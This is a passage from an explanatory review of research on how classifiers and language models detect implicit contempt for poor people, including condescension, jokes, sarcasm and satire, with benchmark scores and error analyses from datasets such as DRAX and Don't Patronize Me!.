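Curto and colleagues say more cautiously that such sentences "may indirectly reinforce" stereotypes. They classify denials like "most poor people aren't violent" as reporting aporophobia, along with complaints about other people's contempt. Neither team tested whether reading a denial makes anyone think worse of poor people. The argument is a good reason to word a defence of poor people carefully, but it only weakly supports treating the defence as abuse.

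Classifiers miss implicit abuse, but they also make the opposite mistake and flag denials of stereotypes as abuse. "All homeless people are drug addicts" and "not all homeless people are drug addicts" differ by one common word, so a classifier that has learned to flag the accusation may also flag the denial. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers made related errors in their sample, mistaking tweets that quoted or mentioned hate for tweets that expressed it. Training a classifier to react more strongly to "homeless" and "addicts" would therefore catch more stereotypes but also flag more posts that dispute them.

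### How well can models detect condescension?

Researchers have tested condescension more than any other form of implicit disrespect for poor people. Pérez-Almendros and colleagues built their dataset from 10,637 paragraphs of news published in 20 English-speaking countries between 2010 and 2018, which they found by searching for ten keywords, including "homeless" and "poor families". Two annotators marked each paragraph as condescending, borderline or not condescending, and a third decided the cases where one had chosen condescending and the other not condescending. This produced 995 condescending paragraphs, about 9% of the total.

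The annotators then marked the condescending passages within those paragraphs. Paragraphs found by searching for "homeless" or "poor families" make up 19% of the dataset but contain 33% of these passages, so journalists appear to patronise poor people more than most of the other groups. The dataset excludes anything openly offensive or hostile.

People found the task difficult too. The two main annotators had a kappa of only 0.41 across the three labels, and it rose to 0.61 when the researchers excluded every paragraph that either annotator had called borderline.

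In 2022 the same researchers used the dataset for a contest at SemEval, an annual event where teams compete on the same language task. *SemEval-2022 Task 4* (Perez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2022) reports that 77 teams trained their systems on 10,469 paragraphs and tested them on 3,898 new ones. The winning system, which combined several RoBERTa models, had an F1 of 0.65 on condescending paragraphs, compared with 0.49 for a basic RoBERTa model. The winner missed about a third of the condescending paragraphs, and about a third of its flags were wrong. The real task is harder, because the test excluded borderline paragraphs, which the organisers had labelled 2 on their five-point scale.

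A basic RoBERTa model had a higher F1, 0.71, in the original 2020 paper, but that test was probably easier. About a quarter of the test paragraphs must have been condescending, because random guesses had a precision of 25%, and the precision of random guessing equals the share of positive examples. In the contest's training data, the share was roughly a tenth.

Teams could also enter a second contest, in which systems had to identify the type of condescension:

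| Type of condescension | What the writer does | Best F1 of any team |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced power relations | Presents the writer's group as able to rescue others | 0.66 |
| Shallow solution | Offers a small act of charity as life-changing | 0.56 |
| Compassion | Describes hardship in flowery, pitying language | 0.54 |
| The poorer, the merrier | Praises people for their hardship | 0.47 |
| Authority voice | Speaks for a group or tells it what to do | 0.43 |
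| Metaphor | Softens hardship with a figure of speech | 0.43 |
| Presupposition | Relies on a stereotype or unsupported assumption | 0.42 |

Presupposition has the lowest score, though metaphor and authority voice are very close. The 2020 paper suggests that presuppositions are harder to recognise because a model needs knowledge of the world to judge whether an assumption is reasonable, whereas words such as "us", "they" and "help" often reveal unbalanced power relations. The annotators also agreed less about presuppositions than about compassion, so some of the apparent errors may come from disputable labels.

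The 2020 RoBERTa model's mistakes also show that it relies on vocabulary. It wrongly flagged a paragraph that criticised a government in emotional language about "shocking failures" and "excruciating pressure" in social care, but missed one recommending that children at summer camps make sandwiches for the homeless.

Later models have improved less than their scores suggest. *PclGPT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the language model Llama 2 trained on about a million Reddit texts and then on labelled examples of condescension. On the *Don't Patronize Me!* data, this model had an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for RoBERTa. But this F1 averages the scores for condescending and ordinary paragraphs, and ordinary ones are easy to classify. If about one paragraph in ten is condescending, the winning system from 2022 would also have scored about 0.81 by this measure.

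In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored only 0.54 when the researchers gave it a definition but no examples. By the same rough calculation, a program that never flagged anything would score 0.48. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its score is a poor guide to current ones. The smaller models still perform poorly. Xiang and colleagues trained BERT, the model RoBERTa is based on, and reached an F1 of 0.53 on condescending paragraphs they had held back from training. When they added nine altered copies of each condescending example to correct the imbalance, the model flagged nearly everything.

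Wang, Li and colleagues found that their model and several others detected condescension towards poor families and homeless people better than condescension towards migrants and immigrants. They suggest that pity for poor people uses more recognisable language. The training data may also explain the difference, since they contain 1,157 condescending passages from paragraphs found by searching for "homeless" or "poor families" but 228 from those found by searching for "migrant" or "immigrant".

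Despite these results, general toxicity classifiers may still miss such pity. The same study found that Perspective gave condescending texts much lower toxicity scores than hateful ones, in both English and Chinese.

### One classifier or several?

The linguist Michael Wiegand and his colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers should build a separate model for each subtype of implicit abuse. Their reasoning applies to the forms described above, because spotting a hidden target takes different knowledge from spotting a presupposition. They later built separate datasets for abusive comparisons, abusive euphemisms and abusive statements about identity groups.

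Wiegand's team built a dataset on identity groups by searching for tweets in which gay people, Jews, Muslims or women are the subject of a negative verb, as in "Muslims bungle everything". In *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on this dataset makes a classifier too narrow. They trained three simple classifiers on it and tested them on similar tweets, then on implicitly abusive tweets that other researchers had collected without requiring this sentence pattern.

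| Classifier | F1 on similar tweets | F1 on more varied tweets | F1 on varied tweets after adding some to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Random forest | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Performance fell by 15 to 21 points on the varied tweets. The wider range of target groups explains only part of the drop. When Parent and colleagues counted only attacks on the four groups in the training data, the best classifier still reached just 0.65. Adding a fifth of the varied tweets to the training data restored most of the lost performance, which shows that the varied tweets were not inherently much harder to classify.

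A classifier trained on sentences like "homeless people ruin parks" would therefore probably miss the tweet about leaving out drugs and alcohol. The experiment shows that each model needs examples with varied wording, but it does not refute Wiegand's argument for separate models. It is limited evidence about modern systems because Parent and colleagues tested no large language models. They feared that the test tweets might be in those models' training data.

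More advanced models have the same weakness. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) reports that BERT scored 77.7% when trained and tested on the Implicit Hate Corpus, but 56.9% and 53.3% on two other datasets. That corpus, also known as Latent Hatred, contains 22,056 tweets from American extremist accounts, according to *When to Invoke* (2026). It pairs each of its 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets with a plain statement of what the tweet implies. For the tweet about drugs and alcohol, the statement might be "homeless people are addicts".

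A training method that uses these implied statements modestly improved BERT's scores on the other two datasets, to 61.4% and 59.2%. An earlier method had already reached 65.2% and 59.1%.

Many researchers still pay little attention to implicit hate. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 studies of hate speech detection published between 2017 and 2025. Only 17 of the studies (30.4%) fully addressed implicit hate. This figure does not measure how well their models performed.

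### Have large language models closed the gap?

Large language models are better equipped than BERT to detect implicit abuse because they contain far more information about the world and can write out their reasoning. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that these advantages help most when researchers combine the model with additional processing steps.

Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, sort implicit hate by what a reader needs to recognise it. Some posts are clear from their wording. Others hide their target. For example, "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea" can allude to enslaved Africans thrown overboard. The rest depend on missing context, as when someone calls a woman "brave" for her clothes, which could be praise or mockery. Their system handles each type differently, asking a language model to explain possible hidden targets and using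 written guidelines to infer missing context.

The tests used two English and two Chinese datasets. GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3, given only a prompt and five examples, did worse than several systems that added explanations or a structured argument. On the English datasets, those systems also ran on GPT-4, so the improvement came from the extra steps, not a better model. Such steps could also help classifiers detect contempt for the poor. A classifier needs an explanation of whom a post about food stamps targets, and it needs to see the conversation around the tweet about drugs and alcohol.

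Current models detect explicit hate fairly well but implicit hate much less well, according to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025). A common approach to implicit hate is to give the model background information, which the paper generates with language models for tweets from the Latent Hatred dataset. GPT-4o also often misread hateful metaphors in research by Zeng and colleagues, cited in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026).

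Tonneau and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, on their sample of ordinary tweets. With a prompt but no examples, it caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but it also flagged many others, so its precision was very low. The test covered hate in general, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5.1 handles implicit hate. The test also followed Twitter's policy on hateful conduct, which covers only attacks on protected groups. If GPT-5.1 correctly flagged contempt for homeless people, that would probably have counted as a mistake.

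Precision is also low partly because hate is rare on an ordinary feed. Only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, so even a model that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would have a precision of 21%.

Large language models have therefore narrowed the gap but not closed it, at least up to GPT-5.1, the newest model in these tests. More capable models have since appeared and may already avoid some of the remaining errors. Other errors will persist however capable the models become, because people disagree about the right answer. Tonneau and colleagues note that even trained annotators agree only moderately on what counts as hate.

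## Why do jokes and sarcasm escape detection?

Sarcastic writers say the opposite of what they mean, so a classifier that relies on their words can mistake contempt for praise. A demeaning joke leaves the insult unstated, and the audience has to supply a stereotype to get it. No published study appears to have measured how often classifiers miss jokes or sarcasm aimed at poor people. In a 2026 test that covered other targets, the best language model caught nearly nine in ten harmful jokes in plain text, but only half of the subtler ones in memes.

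### How sarcasm misleads a classifier

*Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), a study of sexism in social media videos, defines irony as wording that conveys the opposite of its literal meaning, and sarcasm as a type of irony. Frenda, Patti and Rosso write in *When Sarcasm Hurts* (2023) that sarcasm is biting and mocks a victim, which makes it well suited to hate speech.

A sarcastic post might read, "How generous of the homeless to decorate our park with their lovely tents." In the simple word-weight model from the previous section, words that appear mostly in harmless comments have negative weights. Suppose "generous" has a weight of −0.6, "lovely" −0.8 and "homeless" 0.1, with the same starting value of −3. The total is −4.3, which gives a score of 0.01. The sarcastic praise has lowered the score below the 0.05 that the model gives a post containing only neutral words.

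A model such as RoBERTa takes context into account, so it could learn that praise for tents in a park is rarely sincere. But sarcasm uses the same words as sincere writing. Someone might sincerely write that it was generous of a homeless man to share his lunch. To tell that post from a sarcastic one praising tents, a model needs to know how most people feel about tents in their park.

### What a joke leaves unsaid

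One joke in the *Harm or Humor* test collection (Sharshar, Elgendy et al., 2026) compares the speaker's wife to a treasure because finding her would take a map and a shovel. The listener has to infer that he killed and buried her. No word in the joke refers to violence, and the annotators labelled it implicitly harmful.

That joke needs only some knowledge of pirates, but a joke about a group often needs a stereotype. According to incongruity theories of humour, people laugh when something clashes with their expectations and they find a way to make sense of it. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) cites these theories to explain why stereotypes can make a joke seem funnier. Stereotypes are a convenient way to make sense of a punchline because nearly everyone in the audience knows them, including people who don't believe them.

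People may also be more lenient towards contempt when it is expressed as a joke. *Everybody Hurts, Sometimes Overview of HUrtful HUmour at IberLEF 2023* (Labadie Tamayo, 2023) describes humour as an efficient way to spread prejudice because it mostly evades moral judgement. If annotators label demeaning jokes as acceptable, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to do the same.

*SemEval-2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021), a contest on humour and offence, provides some evidence that humour softens offence. Twenty Americans rated each of 10,000 texts. Among jokes from Reddit, those rated funnier tended to be rated less offensive (a correlation of −0.42), but among tweets there was no clear relationship (−0.03). The Reddit result would also arise if offended people didn't find the jokes funny. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show people the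 same insult with and without the joke.

### A joke about drink and poor families

In their Twitter study, Kiritchenko and colleagues paraphrase one tweet from the topic about alcohol as "Drinks and deadbeat are the most beloved members of poor families."

Calling drink one of the family's "members" is figurative and means that these families are as attached to alcohol as they would be to a person. A deadbeat is someone who avoids work or fails to support his children. A family has good reason to resent him, so "beloved" is either ironic or a claim that poor families love the wrong people. "Most beloved" also ranks drink and the deadbeat above everyone else in the household, including any children. The tweet seems to describe all poor families, because it does not say "some poor families".

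None of this is funny unless the reader brings the belief that poor people drink and avoid work. Replacing "poor families" with "dentists' families" makes the sentence puzzling rather than funny, because dentists have no such reputation.

The words give a classifier little help. Suppose "deadbeat" has a weight of 1.5, "drinks" 0.2, "families" −0.3 and "beloved" −1. The total is −2.6 and the score is 0.07. Without "beloved" the score would be 0.17, so the word that conveys the mockery makes the tweet look more harmless. A better model might recognise "deadbeat" as an insult, but it would still have to determine that the insult applies to poor families in general and not to one absent father.

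These weights are invented, and Kiritchenko and colleagues do not report how any classifier scored the tweet. Their paraphrase may also have changed the joke, because jokes depend on exact wording more than most sentences do.

### Who is speaking, and to whom?

Even a reader who understood the text of this tweet perfectly could misjudge it without knowing who wrote it or what it was replying to. The writer might be a rich person sneering at the poor, or someone joking bitterly about growing up with a drunken father. If the tweet was a reply to a politician who had blamed poor parents for their children's hunger, it might be mocking the politician.

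People find it hard to judge from a post alone whether the writer belongs to the group it refers to. *Social Bias Frames* (2019) introduced the Social Bias Inference Corpus, whose annotators judged whether each writer seemed to belong to that group. The paper reports that they agreed 94% of the time, but mostly because the answer was nearly always no. After correction for chance, their agreement was only 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of the models trained on these labels never answered yes.

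Written posts also lack tone of voice. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) compares systems that use different combinations of words, sound and video. With words and video, the larger models reached an F1 of 64.6% on an English dataset and 67.4% on a Chinese one. Adding sound raised these to 73.3% and 74.7%. Writers can partly replace tone of voice with punctuation, emoji or a hashtag, but deadpan sarcasm works by leaving such signals out.

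### Jokes and sarcasm in the data on poor people

The DRAX guidelines list jokes, negative stereotypes and negative statements as forms of verbal rejection, so a joke that demeans poor people counts as direct aporophobia. Curto and colleagues do not report how many of the tweets are jokes or how often models misclassify them, and the 2023 study gives no error rates for humour or sarcasm.

The DRAX labels do not mark jokes separately, and some examples in the guidelines are hard to classify. In one, the writer claims to check every room for a homeless man who might be hiding in the carpet. The guidelines treat this as fear of poor people, but the absurd hiding place suggests a joke, perhaps one that makes fun of such fears.

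The Unhealthy Comments Corpus labels sarcasm as one of six types of potentially unhealthy comment, but so few of its comments mention the poor that a model could learn almost nothing about sarcasm aimed at them. The label also does not record the target of the sarcasm, so a comment that sneers at welfare claimants and one that sneers at a minister for cutting their benefits would both count as sarcastic.

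Jokes about poor people are easiest to find in the Social Bias Inference Corpus. About 31% of its posts come from three Reddit forums for offensive humour: 10,095 from r/darkJokes, 3,483 from r/meanJokes and 356 from r/offensiveJokes. Annotators labelled 60 of the 68 texts aimed at poor people as offensive, mainly because of jokes from such forums.

The order of the questions also contributed. Annotators named a target group only after marking a post as potentially offensive, so a joke about homeless people that every annotator found harmless could not be among the 68.

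A model that called every one of these texts offensive would be right 88% of the time. It could do this by treating the word "homeless", or the question-and-punchline format, as a sign of offence, without learning what makes a joke demeaning. Eight counterexamples are too few to prevent that. The texts would also include few gentle jokes about being broke, or jokes in which a beggar outwits a banker, because people don't go to r/offensiveJokes for those.

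Besides labelling the posts in the corpus, annotators wrote down the stereotype behind each post that referred to a group. For example, for a joke about being unable to pronounce Korean artists' names, they wrote that Koreans "have weird names". These statements are more useful than the labels because they could help a model learn what a joke assumes. The best model the paper tested had an F1 of 79% at recognising offensive posts, but the paper describes the models as ineffective at spelling out what the posts implied.

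### Earlier tests on other targets

Research on humour and abuse before large language models mostly concerned women, ethnic and sexual minorities, immigrants and overweight people. It is only indirect evidence about poor people, but it shows which parts of the problem are hard.

It is easy to recognise that a text is meant to be funny. The best system in the contest organised by Meaney and colleagues did this with an F1 of 0.985. Judging how funny a joke was proved much harder, and people barely agreed about it themselves. Their agreement on humour ratings was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.52 on offence ratings.

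The organisers also tried to stop systems from relying on the names of groups. They picked 1,000 jokes in which a word such as "fat" described the joke's target, and 1,000 in which a similar word appeared but the joke was about something else. One joke of the second kind says not to worry if a fat man kidnaps you, because the speaker has asked Santa for you as a present. A similar set of jokes about poor people would test whether a model can tell a joke at their expense from one that only mentions them. The contest was not designed for that, and its keyword list put "homeless" under national origin, next to "Irish" and "Polish", and "redneck" under body type.

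HUHU, a 2023 contest on hurtful humour, used 3,449 Spanish tweets about women and feminists, LGBTI people, immigrants and racial minorities, and overweight people. The best system had an F1 of 0.82 in the humour task, according to ODESIA's *HUHU*, a page on a Spanish benchmarking site. Every tweet in that task was prejudiced, and the systems only had to identify which ones were meant to be funny. A moderator has to decide which jokes are prejudiced, which this score doesn't measure.

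Frenda and colleagues added information about sarcasm to a hate-speech detector for Italian tweets about the integration of minorities, and it outperformed the best earlier systems. In her doctoral thesis, Frenda (2022) reports that information about sarcasm also helped systems find stereotypes in tweets. Of the older results, this is the most promising for detecting contempt for the poor, because a signal that a post is sarcastic can help a model avoid taking words like "generous" literally. However, the signal does not identify whom the writer is mocking.

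### Do large language models get the joke?

Sharshar and colleagues collected 3,000 written jokes, about 6,000 memes and 1,200 short videos, mostly in English and Arabic. Seven volunteers labelled every item as safe, explicitly harmful or implicitly harmful, and a majority vote decided the final label. The researchers then asked language models whether each item was harmful. The table shows the recall of four commercial models on the English jokes and memes.

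| Model | Text, explicit | Text, implicit | Memes, explicit | Memes, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.4% | 87.9% | 88.5% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o | 79.4% | 78.7% | 80.5% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 76.4% | 81.2% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 65.3% | 61.3% | 10.5% |

GPT-5.2 found implicit harm in written jokes almost as well as explicit harm, so the difficulty that stopped older classifiers has largely disappeared for that model in English. Its recall on implicitly harmful jokes was lower in Arabic, at 71.9%. Memes remain difficult because a harmless caption and a harmless picture can combine into an insult. In an invented example, a photograph of a tent with the caption "Finally a homeowner" mocks homeless people.

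Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in every column. The researchers read its answers and found that it often treated harmful jokes as harmless fun.

The scores for written jokes may overstate how well these models would do on contempt for the poor. The annotation guidelines define harm by theme. A joke is harmful if it contains sexual, violent, racial, religious, historical or disability-related material that could cause discomfort, and safe if it contains none. A model can often detect a theme without understanding the joke. Poverty is not on the list, so a strict reading would count the tweet about drink and deadbeats as safe. The dataset does not record types of harm, so nobody can calculate a separate score for jokes about poor people.

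*D-HUMOR* (2025), another collection of memes, also has no separate label for poor people. Its 4,397 memes from Reddit are labelled for dark humour and its target: gender, mental health, violence, race, disability or "other", which would have to include poor people. The best system, which also used written explanations of each meme, recognised dark humour with 75% accuracy. Systems that used only the text or only the picture did worse.

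Sarcasm also remains difficult for language models. *Sarc7* (2025) tested whether they could name seven types, including deadpan, polite and raging sarcasm, and the best F1 score was 0.37, from Gemini 2.5. Naming the type is harder than noticing sarcasm, and people might well disagree about the types, so the score is weak evidence about moderation. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, is more relevant. It concludes that making models larger does not guarantee that they will understand sarcasm that depends on culture or context. It also cites a benchmark on which models trained on English from countries where it is the main native language did worse on varieties from elsewhere, especially at sarcasm. A detector trained mostly on American tweets may therefore misread sarcasm about poverty from India or Nigeria.

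### When satire looks like contempt

Satirists often attack a view by pretending to hold it. In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift recommends that poor Irish parents sell their babies as food for the rich. He was attacking the indifference of people with money and power, but the essay describes the poor as livestock. If a classifier judged each sentence separately, most of them would deserve a flag.

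Tweets that mock contempt for the poor have the same problem on a smaller scale. One example in the DRAX guidelines reads, "So a theft automatically equates to a homeless person?" In another, the writer says the part about being allowed to shoot the homeless is what puts people off. The guidelines label both tweets as reporting aporophobia because the writers are ridiculing somebody else's view. But a classifier may react to the words themselves, since one tweet links homeless people with theft and the other mentions shooting them. Nobody has reported how many of the false alarms in the DRAX test were sarcastic tweets.

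Research on other groups suggests that such mistakes are common. *Beyond Binary Classification* lists irony both as a way to express sexism and as a way to speak out against it. Meaney and colleagues found that even the ten best systems in their contest wrongly rated many ironic jokes as highly offensive. In one joke, the question is why Black people eat fried chicken, and the answer is that it tastes good. The question sets up a racist punchline that never comes, but the systems apparently reacted to the question. Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial services they audited missed implicit hate and flagged too much speech that opposes hate.

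Large language models make the same kind of error when they classify a comment without the rest of the conversation. In *Moderating Harm* (2025), which tested models on YouTube comments, a GPT model flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!" as bullying, and Claude and Gemini flagged jokes that human reviewers thought harmless. The paper attributes these errors partly to missing conversation history and partly to a lack of knowledge about how people normally talk on the site.

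False alarms matter more for jokes than the test scores suggest. GPT-5.2's results on English text imply that it wrongly flagged about 70 of the 917 safe jokes, or 8%. That rate seems tolerable in a test where more than half of the jokes are harmful, but on a website where only 5% were harmful, the same error rates would mean that most of the flagged jokes were safe.

Some satire will remain ambiguous even to a careful human moderator. An anonymous tweet recommending euthanasia for poor people could come from someone who favours it, as some users in the 2023 Twitter study did, or from a satirist who, like Swift, is angry about how poor people are treated.

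## How well do models built for the task perform?

Models trained or instructed to find contempt for poor people do better than general toxicity classifiers but still make many mistakes. On DRAX, the best of them has an F1 of 0.64 and labels more than half of the neutral tweets as aporophobic. Language models used to detect bias against homeless people also tend to overreport it. Part of the problem is the labels, because people disagree about which posts express contempt.

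### How Curto and colleagues built DRAX

Curto and colleagues chose tweets by topic to avoid the drawbacks of random sampling and of searching for abusive keywords. They used BERTopic, as the 2023 Twitter study did, to sort 600,000 tweets from late 2022 into 142 topics. They hid the search terms, such as "homeless", so that the program would group tweets by what users wrote about poor people rather than by the terms they used for them. About 42% of the tweets fitted no topic.

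The researchers read typical words and tweets from the topics and picked 15 topics that seemed relevant, including crime, smell, encampments, the military, the courts and blame. They aimed for about 250 tweets from each of four topics with varied content (crime, drugs, immigrants and race) and about 100 from each of the others. This method depends less on keywords, but it misses any contempt in the other 127 topics or in the ungrouped tweets, because annotators never saw those tweets.

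Most tweets with a known location came from North America. To correct for this, the researchers sampled as evenly as they could across five world regions and a sixth group of tweets from elsewhere or unknown locations. The groups range from 202 tweets (South Asia) to 379 (elsewhere or unknown). Most regions still have one dominant country. The United States accounts for 348 of the 377 North American tweets, and the United Kingdom for 318 of the 361 European ones.

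Three of the paper's authors did the labelling. Two of them labelled 25 tweets from each topic, wrote the guidelines and trained the third, with advice from charities and public bodies that work on poverty. Two people then labelled each tweet separately. Cohen's kappa turns their 71% agreement into a score as follows:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who labelled tweets at random, in the proportions of the finished dataset, would agree on 0.286² + 0.398² + 0.316² = 34% of them. The annotators agreed on 71%, which gives a kappa of (0.71 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34) = 0.56, close to the published 0.57. Their agreement was therefore a little over halfway between random and perfect agreement.

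The annotators dropped 13 tweets that lacked context while settling their disagreements. The final dataset has 520 tweets that express aporophobia directly, 723 that report it and 573 that do neither. An outside team would probably agree with these labels less often than the annotators agreed with one another, because the annotators had written or studied the same guidelines.

Direct aporophobia makes up 34% of the North American tweets, 27% of the European ones, 25% of those from Africa and Oceania, and 18% of those from South Asia. These figures do not measure how common contempt is in each region, because the researchers picked the topics for their hostility and then took similar numbers of tweets from each region.

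### A scale from insult to extermination

Curto and colleagues also classified the forms of aporophobia. They based their taxonomy on *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), in which the psychologist Gordon Allport ranked the ways people act on prejudice, from hostile talk to mass killing.

| Degree | Can a tweet express it directly? | Example in the guidelines (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Antilocution (speaking ill of a group) | Yes | Most homeless people are mentally ill |
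| Avoidance and fear | Yes | That is the place to move, with no homeless people and no migrants |
| Discrimination | No, only report it | Prison is for poor people |
| Physical attack | No, only report it | Two people arrested for beating an old homeless man |
| Extermination | No, only report it | None |

A tweet can call for discrimination or violence, but the researchers reason that it can only report them because they happen offline. Their taxonomy allows extermination only as something a writer reports about others, yet the paper's example, "poor people should be euthanized", states the writer's own opinion.

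The guidelines avoid this problem for some tweets by classing calls to jail homeless people as antilocution. That puts a demand for work camps at the same level as a remark that poor people smell, though a moderator would want to treat the two very differently. A classifier could not learn the difference from DRAX anyway, because the annotators gave each tweet one of the three main labels and did not record its degree.

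### Scores on DRAX

The researchers trained four BERT-family models on the 1,230 earlier tweets and tested them on the same 586 tweets used to test the off-the-shelf classifiers. They also gave five large language models a short definition of each label, with or without nine example tweets. For each language model, they tried 20 prompts and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of tweets.

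| Model | F1 after training on DRAX | F1 with nine examples | F1 with no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | – | – |
| BERTweet | 0.63 | – | – |
| DistilBERT | 0.62 | – | – |
| BERT | 0.61 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | – | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | – | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.54 | 0.49 |

A program that always answered "reporting" would have an F1 of 0.22, so all of these models learned or knew something useful. With only 586 test tweets, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, too wide to rank the best few models. But about 1,200 labelled tweets were enough to bring RoBERTa, a small model by current standards, level with GPT-4o.

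RoBERTa reached 0.80 in the earlier comparison with off-the-shelf classifiers because it only had to separate direct aporophobia from everything else. Here it also had to distinguish tweets that criticise contempt for poor people from unrelated tweets.

The annotators did considerably better than any model. They agreed on 71% of the tweets before discussion. If each discussion ended with one of the two original labels, an annotator was right on about half of the rest on average, and so matched the final labels about 85% of the time. RoBERTa matched them 64% of the time.

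### Where the best model goes wrong

RoBERTa performed worst on neutral tweets, labelling more than half of the 184 in the test set as direct or reporting aporophobia. Curto and colleagues describe several patterns in its mistakes but do not count how often each occurs.

Some of RoBERTa's mistakes suggest that it failed to identify who was accusing whom of what. One tweet says that police caught the director of a homeless shelter and a pharmacist dealing opioids there. The tweet doesn't accuse homeless people of anything, but RoBERTa labelled it direct aporophobia. It gave the same label to a tweet complaining that people wrongly assume the homeless to be addicts, drinkers and ex-offenders.

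The model also confused cause and effect, as with the warning that heroin leads to homelessness. Such warnings can closely resemble stereotypes. The guidelines class as direct aporophobia a tweet saying that most of "these folks" are homeless because they are addicts, which also claims that addiction causes homelessness. The tweet differs from a warning because it makes a claim about most of a group, rather than saying that addiction can make people homeless. RoBERTa had only 347 examples of direct aporophobia from which to learn this distinction.

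RoBERTa also tended to mislabel tweets because of their tone, treating formal ones as reports of other people's views and casual ones as direct contempt. It labelled a tweet as reporting when it explained in measured language that businesses avoid poor areas because of crime. It labelled another as contempt when it told someone called Paddy that the government should be able to house both migrants and the homeless. In moderation, this error would favour polite prejudice over a casually worded defence of poor people.

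Finally, the model treated some topics as evidence of contempt. Most tweets in the topic on immigrants and refugees express direct aporophobia, and RoBERTa had trouble identifying the harmless ones. For example, it labelled a tweet as direct aporophobia when the tweet only said it was sad that the world has so many refugees and homeless people.

Curto and colleagues suggest that an F1 of 0.64 may already be enough to track major changes in attitudes after a war, a natural disaster or a new policy. That would work if the model's error rate stayed steady, but these events also change what people talk about. When a war begins, many people tweet sympathetically about refugees, and a model that mistakes the topic for contempt would show a false rise in hostility. To rule this out, researchers would have to label a new sample of tweets after each event.

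### Does a model trained on American tweets work elsewhere?

To test whether sampling evenly across regions had helped, the researchers retrained RoBERTa on only the tweets from North America and the "elsewhere or unknown" group, whose tweets they believe are also mostly American.

| Test tweets from | F1, trained on all regions | F1, trained on two groups | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 0.68 | 0.57 | 11 |
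| Africa | 0.63 | 0.56 | 7 |
| Elsewhere or unknown | 0.61 | 0.55 | 6 |
| Europe | 0.61 | 0.57 | 4 |
| South Asia | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4 |
| North America | 0.67 | 0.64 | 3 |

They conclude that balanced sampling is important. This is plausible, but the experiment also shrank the training set by more than half, because the two groups contain only 42% of DRAX. The smaller size alone must have lowered scores, since the score for "elsewhere or unknown" fell by 6 points even though that group's tweets remained in the training set. The score for Africa fell by 7 points, only one point more.

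Oceania's 11-point loss is harder to explain by the size of the training set. But the test set probably contains only about 75 tweets from Oceania, so the loss amounts to roughly eight tweets. A fairer test would compare the two-group training set with a random sample of the same size from all regions.

### Disputed labels

Some of the errors counted on DRAX depend on labels that a reasonable reader could reject. The clearest example is the tweet "Clean the homeless encampments now!", which the annotators labelled direct aporophobia.

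Under their guidelines, such a tweet might qualify because the wish to exclude or ostracise poor people counts as a form of avoidance. One of their examples is a tweet that wants the streets cleaned up and the "homeless invasion" ended. By this reasoning, a demand to clean the encampments treats the people in them as part of the mess. The guidelines also state that linking poor people with bad behaviour reinforces stereotypes and hinders efforts to reduce poverty, even when the link is factual. They compare this to racist and sexist stereotypes that happen to match current statistics.

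The objection is that the tweet does not describe homeless people. If its writer only wanted the rubbish cleared, the people in the camp may have wanted that too. The tweet about an invasion expresses hostility, but the annotator has to assume it in this one. The label may still be right, since the annotators saw the original wording and the published version is a paraphrase. But the paraphrase could also be read as a complaint about a city's services.

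The position on factual links has stranger results. The guidelines' examples of direct aporophobia include a tweet saying that crime "is a route that many poor people take just to survive", which sounds more like sympathy than contempt. Another example says that Black people are more likely to be homeless and need financial support, which someone could say when arguing for that support.

Tweets that object to housing migrants while citizens sleep on the street also count as direct. The researchers argue that nobody would reject rich migrants on these grounds, so the migrants' poverty is part of the reason for rejecting them. This applies Cortina's theory consistently, but someone who writes such a tweet may be generous towards poor people of their own nationality.

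These labels catch polite stereotypes that most annotators let pass, but a model can be marked wrong on DRAX for a reading that many people would share. Nobody has measured how many of the labels outsiders would dispute.

### Sorting opinions about homelessness

*OATH-Frames* (Ranjit, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) sorts tweets by the kinds of statement they make instead of giving each a single verdict. The tweets date from 2021 to 2023 and contain the word "homeless". Experts in social work devised nine categories. Some cover politics, such as criticism of the government or discussion of spending. Others cover attitudes to homeless people, including harmful generalisations, judgements about who deserves help, and opposition to having homeless people or services for them nearby ("not in my backyard"). A post can belong to several categories, and 54% did. An annotator could therefore record that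 a writer opposes an encampment without deciding whether the writer despises the people in it.

Even experts found these categories hard to apply. When Ranjit and colleagues scored six annotators against one another on 280 posts, the average F1 was 0.55. GPT-4 scored 0.46. It found 64% of the categories the experts had assigned, but only 39% of the categories it assigned were right.

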